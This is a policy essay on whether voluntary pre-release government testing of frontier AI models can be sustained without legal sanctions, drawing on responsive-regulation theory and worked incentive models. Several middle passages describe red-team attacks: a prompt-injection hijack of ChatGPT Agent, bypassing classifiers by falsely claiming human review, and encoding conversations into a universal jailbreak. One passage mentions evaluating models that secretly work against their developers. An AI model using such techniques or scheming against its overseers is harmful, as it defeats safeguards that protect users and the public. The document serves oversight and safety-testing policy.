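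Official figures on British testing don't show how many models developers have withheld. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. That total includes only the models that AISI received.

In August 2026, Narayan made the broader claim that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. This suggests refusals had been rare, but the few exceptions could be the cases where access was contested.

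By late September, AISI was reportedly not going to get to test new models from two of those companies (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House had asked developers to hold models back, so this is not a clear case of a company hiding a dangerous result. But it shows that companies can suddenly have more reason to withhold models, even when that reason is unrelated to the test, and AISI had no penalty to deter them.

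### The Ada Lovelace Institute's position

Six months after the Bletchley Park summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued against relying on voluntary access. The institute, an independent British research body, had spoken to dozens of people who worked on AI evaluation. Under the heading "Testing without teeth", it described the voluntary agreements as "fraying" and cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it requested.

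The institute also had doubts about the tests that did take place. Testers could usually only send prompts to a model. They could not inspect its training data, which made it harder to judge what dangerous abilities it might have. Many evaluators told the institute that current methods served companies better than the public or regulators. The institute also worried that the released version of a model might differ from the tested one, a risk it called "bait-and-switch". A developer can therefore weaken a test without refusing it, and this would not show up in a count of completed tests.

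The institute compared AI testing with drug approval. Drug companies help regulators decide what clinical trials should measure, but regulators have the final say on whether a drug goes on sale. The institute concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

The institute called for a law that would let AISI and other regulators demand models, training data and documentation, and block releases that appeared too unsafe. Britain could make access a condition of operating in its market of nearly 70 million people. The institute noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, well above AISI's £66 million. It suggested industry might have to pay fees.

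Its conclusion goes further than the evidence. OpenAI fixed the flaws in GPT-5 even though AISI could not have blocked the release, so tests can be useful without approval powers. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that the Ada Lovelace Institute recently called its work "world-leading". One can admire AISI's tests and still doubt that developers will always allow them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, call AISI "highly effective" but warn that its way of working, which depends on early access, has been under threat.

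The institute continued to argue for legal powers. In *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies (2024) drew on case studies of how Britain regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions, and concluded that voluntary initiatives are "no substitute" for oversight by regulators with meaningful enforcement powers. They wanted to keep AISI and the existing commitments but give them a basis in law. The three systems they studied already have such a basis, so the case studies are better evidence of how regulators use powers than of what happens without them.

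IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that the institute also recommended letting regulators scrutinise models and possibly block unsafe ones. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords said the institute considered the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### The Commons committee's diagnosis

MPs reached a similar view in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that, under a voluntary system, Britain has no guarantee that developers will share new models ahead of launch, report incidents, or act when officials and the company disagree about how safe a model is.

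Even a developer that cooperates fully with a test may disagree with AISI about the result. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. A developer could keep its promise in good faith and still release a model that AISI considered dangerous.

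The committee's claim is more cautious than the argument from missing sanctions. Cooperation can continue for years without a guarantee. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and said voluntary cooperation had helped make it possible. It wanted that cooperation protected and strengthened, and it also wanted legislation. A government could reasonably seek a guarantee even if refusals were rare, because a single dangerous model that went untested might do great harm.

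### How companies kept their promises to the White House

If the argument is right, companies should keep unenforced promises more reliably when doing so is cheap or profitable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from eight commitments that the White House obtained from 16 companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and protect their model weights. The White House set up no penalties and no system for monitoring compliance.

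The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For each indicator, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if the evidence was sufficient and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed.

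The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. The earlier group had slightly more time to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were also closer to what those companies already did.

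Results differed just as much between commitments. All 16 companies had published information on what their models could do, which the researchers attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with governments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. That commitment had the lowest average score of the eight, whether the correct figure is the 17 per cent in the paper's abstract or the 22.9 per cent in its results section.

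The commitment to encourage outsiders to report flaws may be more revealing. Companies were supposed to offer rewards or prizes to people who found weaknesses in their AI systems, yet eight of the 16 scored zero and the average score was 34.4 per cent. A company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, but a reward scheme works only if people know about it, so missing evidence is more likely to mean that the company had none.

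Sixteen companies made further promises at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover risk management, accountability and transparency to outsiders. Nine of them had also made the White House commitments by the end of 2024. The other seven, including xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had not, so Wang and colleagues did not score them. They also did not score any company's performance on the Seoul commitments. They did praise Anthropic for publishing a page that matches its promises, including those from Seoul, with the actions it has taken. The page makes the promises easier to check but does not prove that the company has kept them.

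### From public promises to private tests

A low score does not show that a company would refuse to let a government test its models. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. They acknowledge that companies may have kept other promises without publishing proof. Some companies may not have had the right to disclose what they had shared with a government.

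Google scored zero for sharing information with governments, but TIME reported that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. The researchers deliberately excluded press reports, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company shared nothing. They also required non-public information to pass to a government, and they gave OpenAI and Anthropic the point because both had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor.

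Scores can also be too generous. An agreement with a testing body does not show that a developer will hand over a model when doing so is against its interests. Most companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, though many of them made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company acted against the same commitment elsewhere.

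The average is a poor guide to frontier developers because the 16 companies include software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce. The six that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They include all four companies that CEPA lists as having access agreements with AISI.

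Private testing also differs from a public pledge because officials are waiting for the result. A company can neglect a vague public promise for years before anyone investigates. If a developer doesn't provide a model that AISI has requested, officials can complain at once to the company's managers or to ministers, though they may miss subtler evasion.

Finally, the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the companies would have done if they had made no promises, or whether they would have done better under threat of a penalty. Wang and colleagues say there is little evidence so far on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches to AI work better. Their results support the premise that companies neglect some promises when nobody checks, but they don't measure how often a developer would refuse a testing body's request for access to a model.

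### Costs and benefits outside the example

The worked example assumes that a test is worth 4 in both ordinary and contested releases. This may be wrong, because a disaster would harm the developer too, which gives a developer that suspects a serious flaw more reason to want help finding it. If the test were worth 11 in a contested release, the developer would share the model without any threat of a penalty. But it could also look for the flaw itself and keep the result private, so the value of a government test depends on what outside experts can add.

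Developers sometimes make large sacrifices without an order from a regulator. In October 2026 an OpenAI executive, Tom Duff Gordon, told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is the company's own account, but it is evidence that developers don't always put speed first. It is weaker evidence about government testing, because OpenAI was acting on its own judgement and might have resisted the same verdict from AISI.

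TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI has also called for mandatory safety rules, including independent assessments, for the largest developers. The article notes that such rules could benefit rich companies, which can afford to comply more easily than their competitors.

A developer might also prefer mandatory testing because it would apply to its rivals. Suppose half of the cost of 10 in a contested release comes from falling behind a competitor. If the competitor's model must go through the same test, the cost of sharing falls to 5 and the developer's net loss falls from 6 to 1. An expected penalty of just over 1 would then be enough to make the developer share its model. A developer could therefore refuse to volunteer for a test and still support a law that required one.

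## The case that a friendly posture secures access

A developer that wants government testing will agree to it without threats. Scholz left such firms out of his model. The case for a friendly approach is that frontier developers often do want testing. Testers can find flaws before attackers do, and they bring expertise and classified knowledge that companies lack. Their work also makes a company's safety claims more believable and helps it stay on good terms with governments. If these benefits outweigh the drawbacks of sharing its AI model, the developer will keep sharing.

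Goodwill may also give testers more than a legal power would. A statute can require a company to hand over a model and a set of documents, but the company could comply by delivering exactly those and explaining nothing, which would leave the testers with little to work on.

### What developers gain

In July 2025, CAISI specialists working with OpenAI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The specialists first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which gives an AI agent instructions that its user never gave, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites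 where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so people were already using it before the fix.

AISI began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, before GPT-5's release, and continued through its launch in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. This work uncovered the dozen or more flaws in GPT-5 mentioned earlier. OpenAI responded by changing product settings, policy enforcement, and the training of its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for harmful content. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods to get past the whole system, and it set off so many warnings while developing them that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

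Anthropic made a more fundamental change after AISI and CAISI tested several versions of the classifiers that protect its Claude models. The testers got past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats safeguards across many kinds of forbidden request, by encoding conversations so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that technique, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

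Safeguards improved in this period. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports AISI's finding that the time its testers needed to build a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so only part of the improvement can be credited to government testing.

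Two tests in 2026 showed the limits of this kind of help. In six hours, AISI built a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI also defeated GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI says that it worked to block each method AISI had reported and that AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI accepted AISI's help with particular flaws but launched the model without waiting for AISI to stop finding them.

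Classified knowledge is harder for a company to replace than technical skill. A developer can hire security researchers, but it cannot lawfully buy what intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers or weapons programmes. CEPA notes that testing institutes have national security information that developers do not. One of the clearest products of such knowledge is a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic worked on it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, rather than with AISI or CAISI, and put it to use on Claude. A developer could therefore seek this kind of help without giving a testing body access to its models.

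A government test also gives a company credibility that it cannot give itself. Anthropic's page tracking its voluntary commitments lists AISI and CAISI among the outside organisations that have tested its models. The company needed an endorsement more urgently in June 2026, when the US government restricted exports of two of its new models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocked the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. When the restrictions ended, Anthropic told customers in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

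In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government tests. The company clearly valued good relations with Washington highly. However, it made these promises after a government had used a sanction, so they are weak evidence that friendliness alone is enough to secure access.

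Developers also have to please more than one government. In September 2026 AISI faced losing access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Kelly reported, although it had worked closely with both. By October the White House had reversed a decision to block the British tests, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). AISI's usefulness to the companies had not protected it from a dispute in which it had no say.

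Most of these cases come from the companies' own accounts, and companies choose which successes to publicise. None of the accounts describes a developer postponing a launch because of what government testers found. The accounts are good evidence that testing is valuable in ordinary releases, but little evidence about contested ones.

### The pyramid of supports

In later work on responsive regulation, John Braithwaite and his colleagues added a pyramid of supports to the enforcement pyramid, because they had come to think that regulators should look for strengths to build on as well as problems to fix. A regulator climbs the new pyramid when a firm does well, offering more help, praise or reward at each step. Braithwaite expects the best firms to raise the standard of self-regulation and then pull the others up towards it.

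A testing body could build such a ladder from things it already does. A developer that supplied a finished model shortly before launch would get a report on its flaws. One that supplied early versions and internal documents would get weekly meetings between its engineers and the testing team, as OpenAI did in 2025. Public praise might come next. The government could reserve its scarcest help, such as joint research or tests that draw on classified information, for the developers that shared most. Other developers would see that a rival had benefited from giving deep access, and would find it harder to argue that such access was impractical.

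Braithwaite describes this pyramid as a complement to sanctions, and he still holds that firms cooperate at the base of the enforcement pyramid partly because the regulator has shown that it can escalate. Governments in poor countries, like testing bodies without powers, struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. For these governments he proposed "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator enlists other organisations to add pressure.

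A reward attracts firms that want it but has no effect on a firm willing to go without it. If a developer expects to lose its lead over a rival because of a test, a weekly meeting with government experts will not persuade it to allow the test. Support can restrain such a developer only if the developer has come to rely on it and could lose it.

### Withdrawing help as a penalty

In the previous section's example, a threat to stop testing was too weak to make the developer share a contested model. The burden of sharing was 3 for an ordinary release and 10 for a contested one. The developer gave each release 0.8 times the weight of the one before, so all future tests together were worth four times the surplus from one ordinary test.

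Now suppose the testing body hires better specialists and the value of a test rises from 4 to 5.

| | Test worth 4 | Test worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus from an ordinary test | 1 | 2 |
| Value today of all future tests | 4 | 8 |
| Loss from sharing a contested model | 6 | 5 |
| Developer's choice if withholding ends all help | withholds | shares |

A modest improvement has a large effect because it counts twice. It makes future help more valuable, and it makes sharing the present model less costly. If v is the value of a test, the developer shares when

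4(v − 3) > 10 − v,

which means that v must be greater than 4.4. This is the best argument for a body that concentrates on being useful. By improving its tests, it could secure access even to a contested model without any legal power.

This result is fragile, though, because the table assumes that every later release is ordinary. If one release in ten is contested, the average surplus from a test worth 5 falls from 2 to 1.3, and future help is worth 5.2, barely more than the loss of 5. If one in eight is contested, future help is worth 4.5 and the developer withholds access.

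The testing body must also be willing to carry out its threat. Under tit-for-tat, the body forgives a developer as soon as it cooperates again, but a developer that lost the body's help for a single release would lose only 0.8 × 2, or 1.6. Losing help for four releases would bring the loss to 4.7, still less than the developer gains by withholding. The body would have to withdraw its help for five releases in a row to outweigh that gain.

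If the AI Security Institute (AISI) punished a developer by giving up access to its models, AISI would know much less about them while it stayed away. Similarly, a food inspector who punished a dirty restaurant by never visiting it again would please the owner while putting customers at risk. AISI exists partly to tell the government what the most capable models can do, and its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes in-depth access as necessary for its work with developers. A developer would therefore have good reason to doubt that AISI would give up that access as a punishment.

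AISI could keep testing and withhold something else. But if it withheld its findings, it might leave open a flaw that could help someone build a weapon, which would harm the public more than the developer. It could stop praising the developer or end joint research without doing such harm, but this would hurt the developer much less.

Private testers further weaken the threat of losing AISI's help, because a developer would lose only what those testers could not provide. Four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards over more than a month before its launch, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with everything they found.

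### Whether threats drive out goodwill

A friendly body might still do better without sanctions if the threat of punishment made developers less willing to help. Research on taxpayers offers some support for this. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) introduced a collection of studies on how people respond to tax authorities. Much of Braithwaite's work concerned motivational postures, the stances that people take towards an authority. Some people are committed to the tax system, and some give in to the authority without much conviction. Others resist it as unfair, disengage from it, or treat the law as a game to be won. People who pay the same tax can hold different postures, which affect what they do when they see a safe way to cheat.

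She, Katrina Murphy and Monika Reinhart also studied taxpayers whom the authorities had targeted over mass-marketed avoidance schemes. They identified three "selves" among the offenders. The regulator's task is to bring out the self that thinks morally, calm the one that feels oppressed and reason with the one that tries to take control. In the same collection, the economists Lars Feld and Bruno Frey argued that deterrence is not the best way to build people's willingness to pay tax. They thought this willingness grows when the government keeps its side of the bargain and lets citizens take part in decisions. People may then pay even if they get back less in public services than they contribute.

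Vivienne Waller studied a situation closer to that of a testing body when she followed Australian tax officers on visits to used-car dealers. The visits were meant to check registration details and build a cooperative relationship, but the dealers did not believe this because the government already had the information. The officers were unsure whether they should also look for signs of tax evasion, and the tax office sometimes acted on suspicions that arose during a visit. A developer that opened its internal documents to AISI as a partner, and later saw them used in an enforcement case, would have a similar complaint. Governments could reduce that risk by separating testers from enforcers.

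None of this research recommends giving up sanctions. In Valerie Braithwaite's description of responsive regulation, regulators treat people respectfully and listen to their objections, but also increase penalties if people make no genuine effort to comply. The evidence supports using power politely and doesn't extend to regulators that have none.

It is also unclear how well findings about taxpayers apply to companies. The safety researchers who meet AISI every week may be strongly committed to testing and might feel insulted by a threat. The executives who decide on a contested release may care more about the consequences of refusing. After the export restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic offered the government more access and called for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers, which does not suggest that coercion destroyed its goodwill. But the company had just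 got its models back on the market, so it had a strong incentive to sound friendly, whatever its staff thought.

### Partnership in Washington and London

Both testing bodies have presented themselves as the developers' partners. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST said that President Trump had tasked CAISI with protecting the private sector from AI security risks. On this description, CAISI protects developers from outside attackers. British ministers have used similar language. In December 2025, Kanishka Narayan spoke of working directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities, and of using evidence about AI to promote growth and better public services.

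Andy Burnham kept to this approach even when his message became much more alarming. On 30 November 2026, he told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wanted the G20 countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, under which humans would keep control of AI, developers would be open about risks, independent experts would check how developers managed those risks, and the technology would be kept from people who would misuse it. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

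He asked developers only for transparency and responsibility, and he offered them AISI's help with evaluation. 10 Downing Street's statement about his appearance mentions no new power over AI developers. It is firmer with operators of essential services such as energy and water. A bill before Parliament would require them to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines for those that neglect security. The government was therefore willing to threaten possible victims of AI-assisted attacks with penalties, but it relied on persuasion with the companies that make the models.

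Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, two days earlier and pressed him on the pace of progress. On the day of the hearing, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. There is no evidence that the call led to the delay, and Anthropic may have decided on it beforehand, though a supporter of friendly persuasion could point to the timing.

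### Capture without sanctions

The main objection to the friendly approach is that it encourages regulatory capture. A body that depends on a developer for access to its next model has a reason not to upset the developer over the current one. This can affect the results even if nobody is dishonest. Testers might choose milder wording, hold back a report until the company has fixed a flaw, or avoid tests that the company dislikes. Even if each decision is reasonable by itself, together they could leave the public with too favourable a picture.

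AISI's relations with developers show some of the usual warning signs. CEPA reports that the institute recruited staff from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and that this helped build trust with the companies. The cooperative Australian agencies that Braithwaite studied also tended to hire from the industries they oversaw. When the results of the 2025 tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards came out, AISI and NIST both referred readers to the companies' own posts for details, so the companies decided how the public learned about their weaknesses.

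Yet AISI has also published findings that no company would have chosen. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, AISI defeated the cyber safeguards in every round and expected to do so again. In a letter that it published at Burnham's request in November 2026, AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI would hardly have written this if developers had fully captured it.

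Some of the evidence for AISI's independence is weaker than it looks. The quoted passages of the letter concern the whole industry, so no single developer had a particular reason to retaliate. CEPA praises AISI for publishing a warning about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week of getting access, but Anthropic had already called the model too dangerous to release. A harder test would be publishing a damaging finding about one developer's model, against that developer's wishes, while AISI was waiting for access to the developer's next model.

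Developers have some interest in a tester that criticises them, because if AISI approved every model, its approval would soon be worthless for reassuring customers. But the most convenient tester for a developer would be lenient while the public believed it was strict, so this interest does not rule out capture.

### Tripartism and confidential testing

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is tripartism, which gives a public interest group all the information that the regulator has, a place in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. In workplace safety, the group might be a trade union. A firm that wanted a lenient deal would then have to win over two organisations. Since the group might also be captured, Ayres and Braithwaite want its position to be contestable, so that a rival group can replace it if it stops doing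 its job. John Braithwaite considers third parties essential because he thinks money will otherwise capture and corrupt regulation.

Confidential AI testing leaves little room for such a group. A full report on a universal jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it. Developers want to protect trade secrets, and some tests involve classified information. The right to go to court would be useless, because there is no statute on model access to enforce.

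Independent evaluators are the nearest existing equivalent. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, they can see source code, training data and unfinished models, and can talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI has promised public reporting and linked the agreements to a commitment it made to the White House.

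These organisations get the information that tripartism requires, but OpenAI selected them and agreed the terms of their access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. None of the four takes part in the discussions between OpenAI and AISI, so they cannot see whether AISI softened a conclusion. They could still expose a lenient test indirectly, by publishing a serious flaw that AISI had missed or played down.

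A closer equivalent would be a small panel with security clearance that oversaw AISI itself. In Britain, a committee of parliamentarians similarly examines the secret work of the intelligence agencies. A panel for AI testing could include people from consumer, security and civil liberties groups, serving fixed terms so that membership would rotate. It would see which models AISI had requested and received, what the testers found, how the developer responded, and what changes the developer had asked for before publication. It could publish the number of refusals, unresolved findings and disputed edits without revealing how any attack worked.

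Under a voluntary system, however, developers would also have to accept the panel. Because more people would see each finding, the panel would increase the burden of sharing a model. In the worked example with a test worth 5, the developer shares a contested model only if the panel adds less than 0.6 to the burden of every release. Above that, the testing body would lose the access that the panel was meant to protect by guarding against capture.

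## The case that sanctions held by others can support voluntary testing

AISI and CAISI may not need sanctions of their own if other institutions can penalise developers for refusing testing. If a developer refused AISI access, ministers could propose a law, government departments could stop buying the developer's products, or a regulator with its own powers could open an investigation. Scholz's model allows for such outside penalties.

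An outside sanction protects testing only if whoever holds it would learn that a developer had refused access and be willing to act, and if the developer expects this. The developer must also believe that it can avoid the sanction by sharing its model, since a government that punishes developers whether or not they cooperate gives them no reason to do so.

### The shadow of hierarchy

Companies and officials negotiate voluntary arrangements knowing that the state could impose its own rules if the talks fail. Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy". Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation had made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the companies had headed off the legislation, the threat weakened. The two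 industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attributed to their different market incentives.

The same could happen in AI testing. A developer that agrees to tests to avoid a law may succeed, and it then has less reason to keep its word. Legislators also have less reason to prepare for hard cases if the developer hands over models in easy ones.

A credible threat may be necessary for self-regulation, but it is not always enough. Niclas Meyer describes a case in European intermodal transport, which moves the same containers by ship, rail and road, where self-regulation failed. The European Commission threatened to legislate, the industry believed it, and public bodies had a fairly high degree of control over the private negotiations. The shadow of hierarchy should be most likely to work under these conditions, and Meyer calls the outcome puzzling.

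### Networked escalation

John Braithwaite proposes networked escalation for weak regulators, and credits the legal scholar Peter Drahos with the insight behind it. In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, Braithwaite (2005) draws a pyramid in which a poor country's government first leaves an industry to regulate itself. If that fails, the government brings in two partners, such as a campaign group and a professional association, and then two more if the industry still does not improve. The pressure rises with each step, although the government's own powers stay the same.

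The partner can be another state. In Braithwaite's example, Indonesia had little capacity to stop smugglers moving people by boat towards Australia and drew on intelligence from Australian officers stationed in Indonesia. He also describes how a small human rights group might first criticise an abuser on its own, then enlist Human Rights Watch and a foreign embassy, and later add United Nations agencies and investigative journalists. He advises the weak to "actively network with those with power you do not yourself control".

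AISI could build a ladder of this kind. If a developer refused access, AISI might complain to its chief executive, then ask a minister to call. A parliamentary committee could summon the company to explain the refusal in public. Government buyers could suspend a contract, and a foreign regulator with legal powers, such as the European Commission, could make its own inquiries. A developer that ignored the first complaint might take the whole sequence seriously.

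Braithwaite is cautious about how far this can go. He still thinks an enforcement pyramid needs "a big stick" at its peak, and networking only changes who holds it. He also notes that most organisations have too few connections to mount such a campaign. AISI has unusually good connections through its ministry and its work with national security officials, but it cannot make any of these partners act.

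Partners have their own aims, too. When the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from British testers, the government with the most influence over those developers used that influence against AISI. Braithwaite also worries about the opposite case, in which the few organisations able to escalate all want the same thing. Nobody is then left to check them, and they may demand too much. He wants companies to be able to challenge them in the courts and through politics, so that both sides have a reason to negotiate.

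### The legislative threat in numbers

Economists have modelled the most familiar outside sanction, a new law. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) considers a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement. If they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law. The polluter compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it will pass. If a law would cost 24 and has a one-in-four chance of passing, the polluter will accept any agreement that costs it less than 6.

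A voluntary agreement backed by a weak threat of legislation can require only a fraction of what the law would. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the agreement generally leads to more pollution control when the law is more likely to pass. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can achieve the level of control that is best for society, though this is not guaranteed.

In the earlier example of a contested release, sharing the model left the developer worse off by 6. Suppose that a statutory testing regime would leave it worse off by 24 compared with the voluntary one, through fees, paperwork and delayed launches. The developer then has reason to share the model only if withholding it would raise the chance of legislation by more than 25 percentage points, because 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25. At exactly 25, it has no reason to prefer either choice.

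| Chance of a law if the developer shares | Chance of a law if it withholds | Expected cost of withholding | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 2.4 | withholds |
| 10% | 40% | 7.2 | shares |
| 80% | 100% | 4.8 | withholds |

A legislative threat works best while the legislature is visibly undecided. In the last row, a law is nearly certain whatever the developer does, so sharing gives little protection. Once the chance of a law exceeds 75 per cent, refusing cannot raise it by the 25 points needed to make this developer share.

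Delay weakens the threat further. If a law would take effect two releases from now, and the developer gives each release 0.8 times the weight of the one before, its loss from the law is 24 × 0.64, or about 15.4, in today's terms. Withholding a model would then have to raise the chance of legislation by 39 percentage points for the threat to deter the developer. Few single events raise the chance that much, and a confidential refusal would not raise it at all unless somebody told legislators about it.

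The threat of legislation also works only if the developer dislikes the proposed law. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. If Anthropic meant this, the prospect of such a process would not pressure it to accept voluntary testing.

### Free-riding on an industry-wide threat

A testing law would apply to every frontier developer, so each may hope that the others will cooperate enough to prevent it. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to rely on others can make an agreement less likely.

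Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate the problem with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The government wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16. It will impose a tax of $4 a unit on both firms unless they meet the target voluntarily. If both take part, each cuts 2 units, but if only one does, it must cut all 4. The table gives Firm 1's profit, then Firm 2's.

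| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If Firm 2 takes part, Firm 1 earns $100 by staying out and $96 by joining, so it stays out. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 earns $84 by cutting pollution alone and $64 under the tax, so it joins. Either way, one firm takes part and the other free-rides, but the target is still met and the scheme continues. With a stricter target of 12 units, a lone participant would earn only $36, the same as under the tax, and both firms might stay out.

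Dawson and Segerson extend the reasoning to larger industries and find that usually only some firms will join. They also cite a European Environment Agency survey in which small and medium-sized firms often free-rode when a trade association took part on their behalf. The agency worried that this could cause whole agreements to fail.

Partial participation does less harm in their pollution model than it would in AI testing. A tonne of pollution that one firm prevents can make up for a tonne that another emits, but a careful test of Google's model reveals nothing about the dangers of xAI's. A scheme in which most developers cooperate may still leave a dangerous model untested.

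Suppose that four developers each face a contested release and that every refusal raises the chance of a law by 10 points. One refusal then costs each of the four 2.4, or 9.6 in total. A developer that refuses saves 6 and bears only 2.4 of that cost, so all four refuse. Four refusals raise the chance of a law by 40 points, which costs each developer 9.6 and leaves each 3.6 worse off than if all four had shared.

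A government could reduce the problem with consequences that fall only on the developer that refused, such as a lost contract or a public summons to Parliament. Legislators could also announce that they would introduce a bill after a single refusal, which would make each developer's choice decisive. But if one company then refused, the others would face the law whatever they did and would have less reason to keep cooperating.

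### The privacy law that never came

In 2012, the Obama administration tried to back voluntary privacy rules with the threat of legislation. Its Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights set out seven rights over personal data. Companies were to adopt codes of conduct based on these rights, and President Obama promised to work with Congress to put them into law.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, ran talks on the codes. In December 2013 it announced that one group would write a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for facial recognition, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*. Companies and privacy groups met about a dozen times. In June 2015 all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out, having concluded that the industry's lobbyists hopelessly outmatched them, The Intercept (2015) reported.

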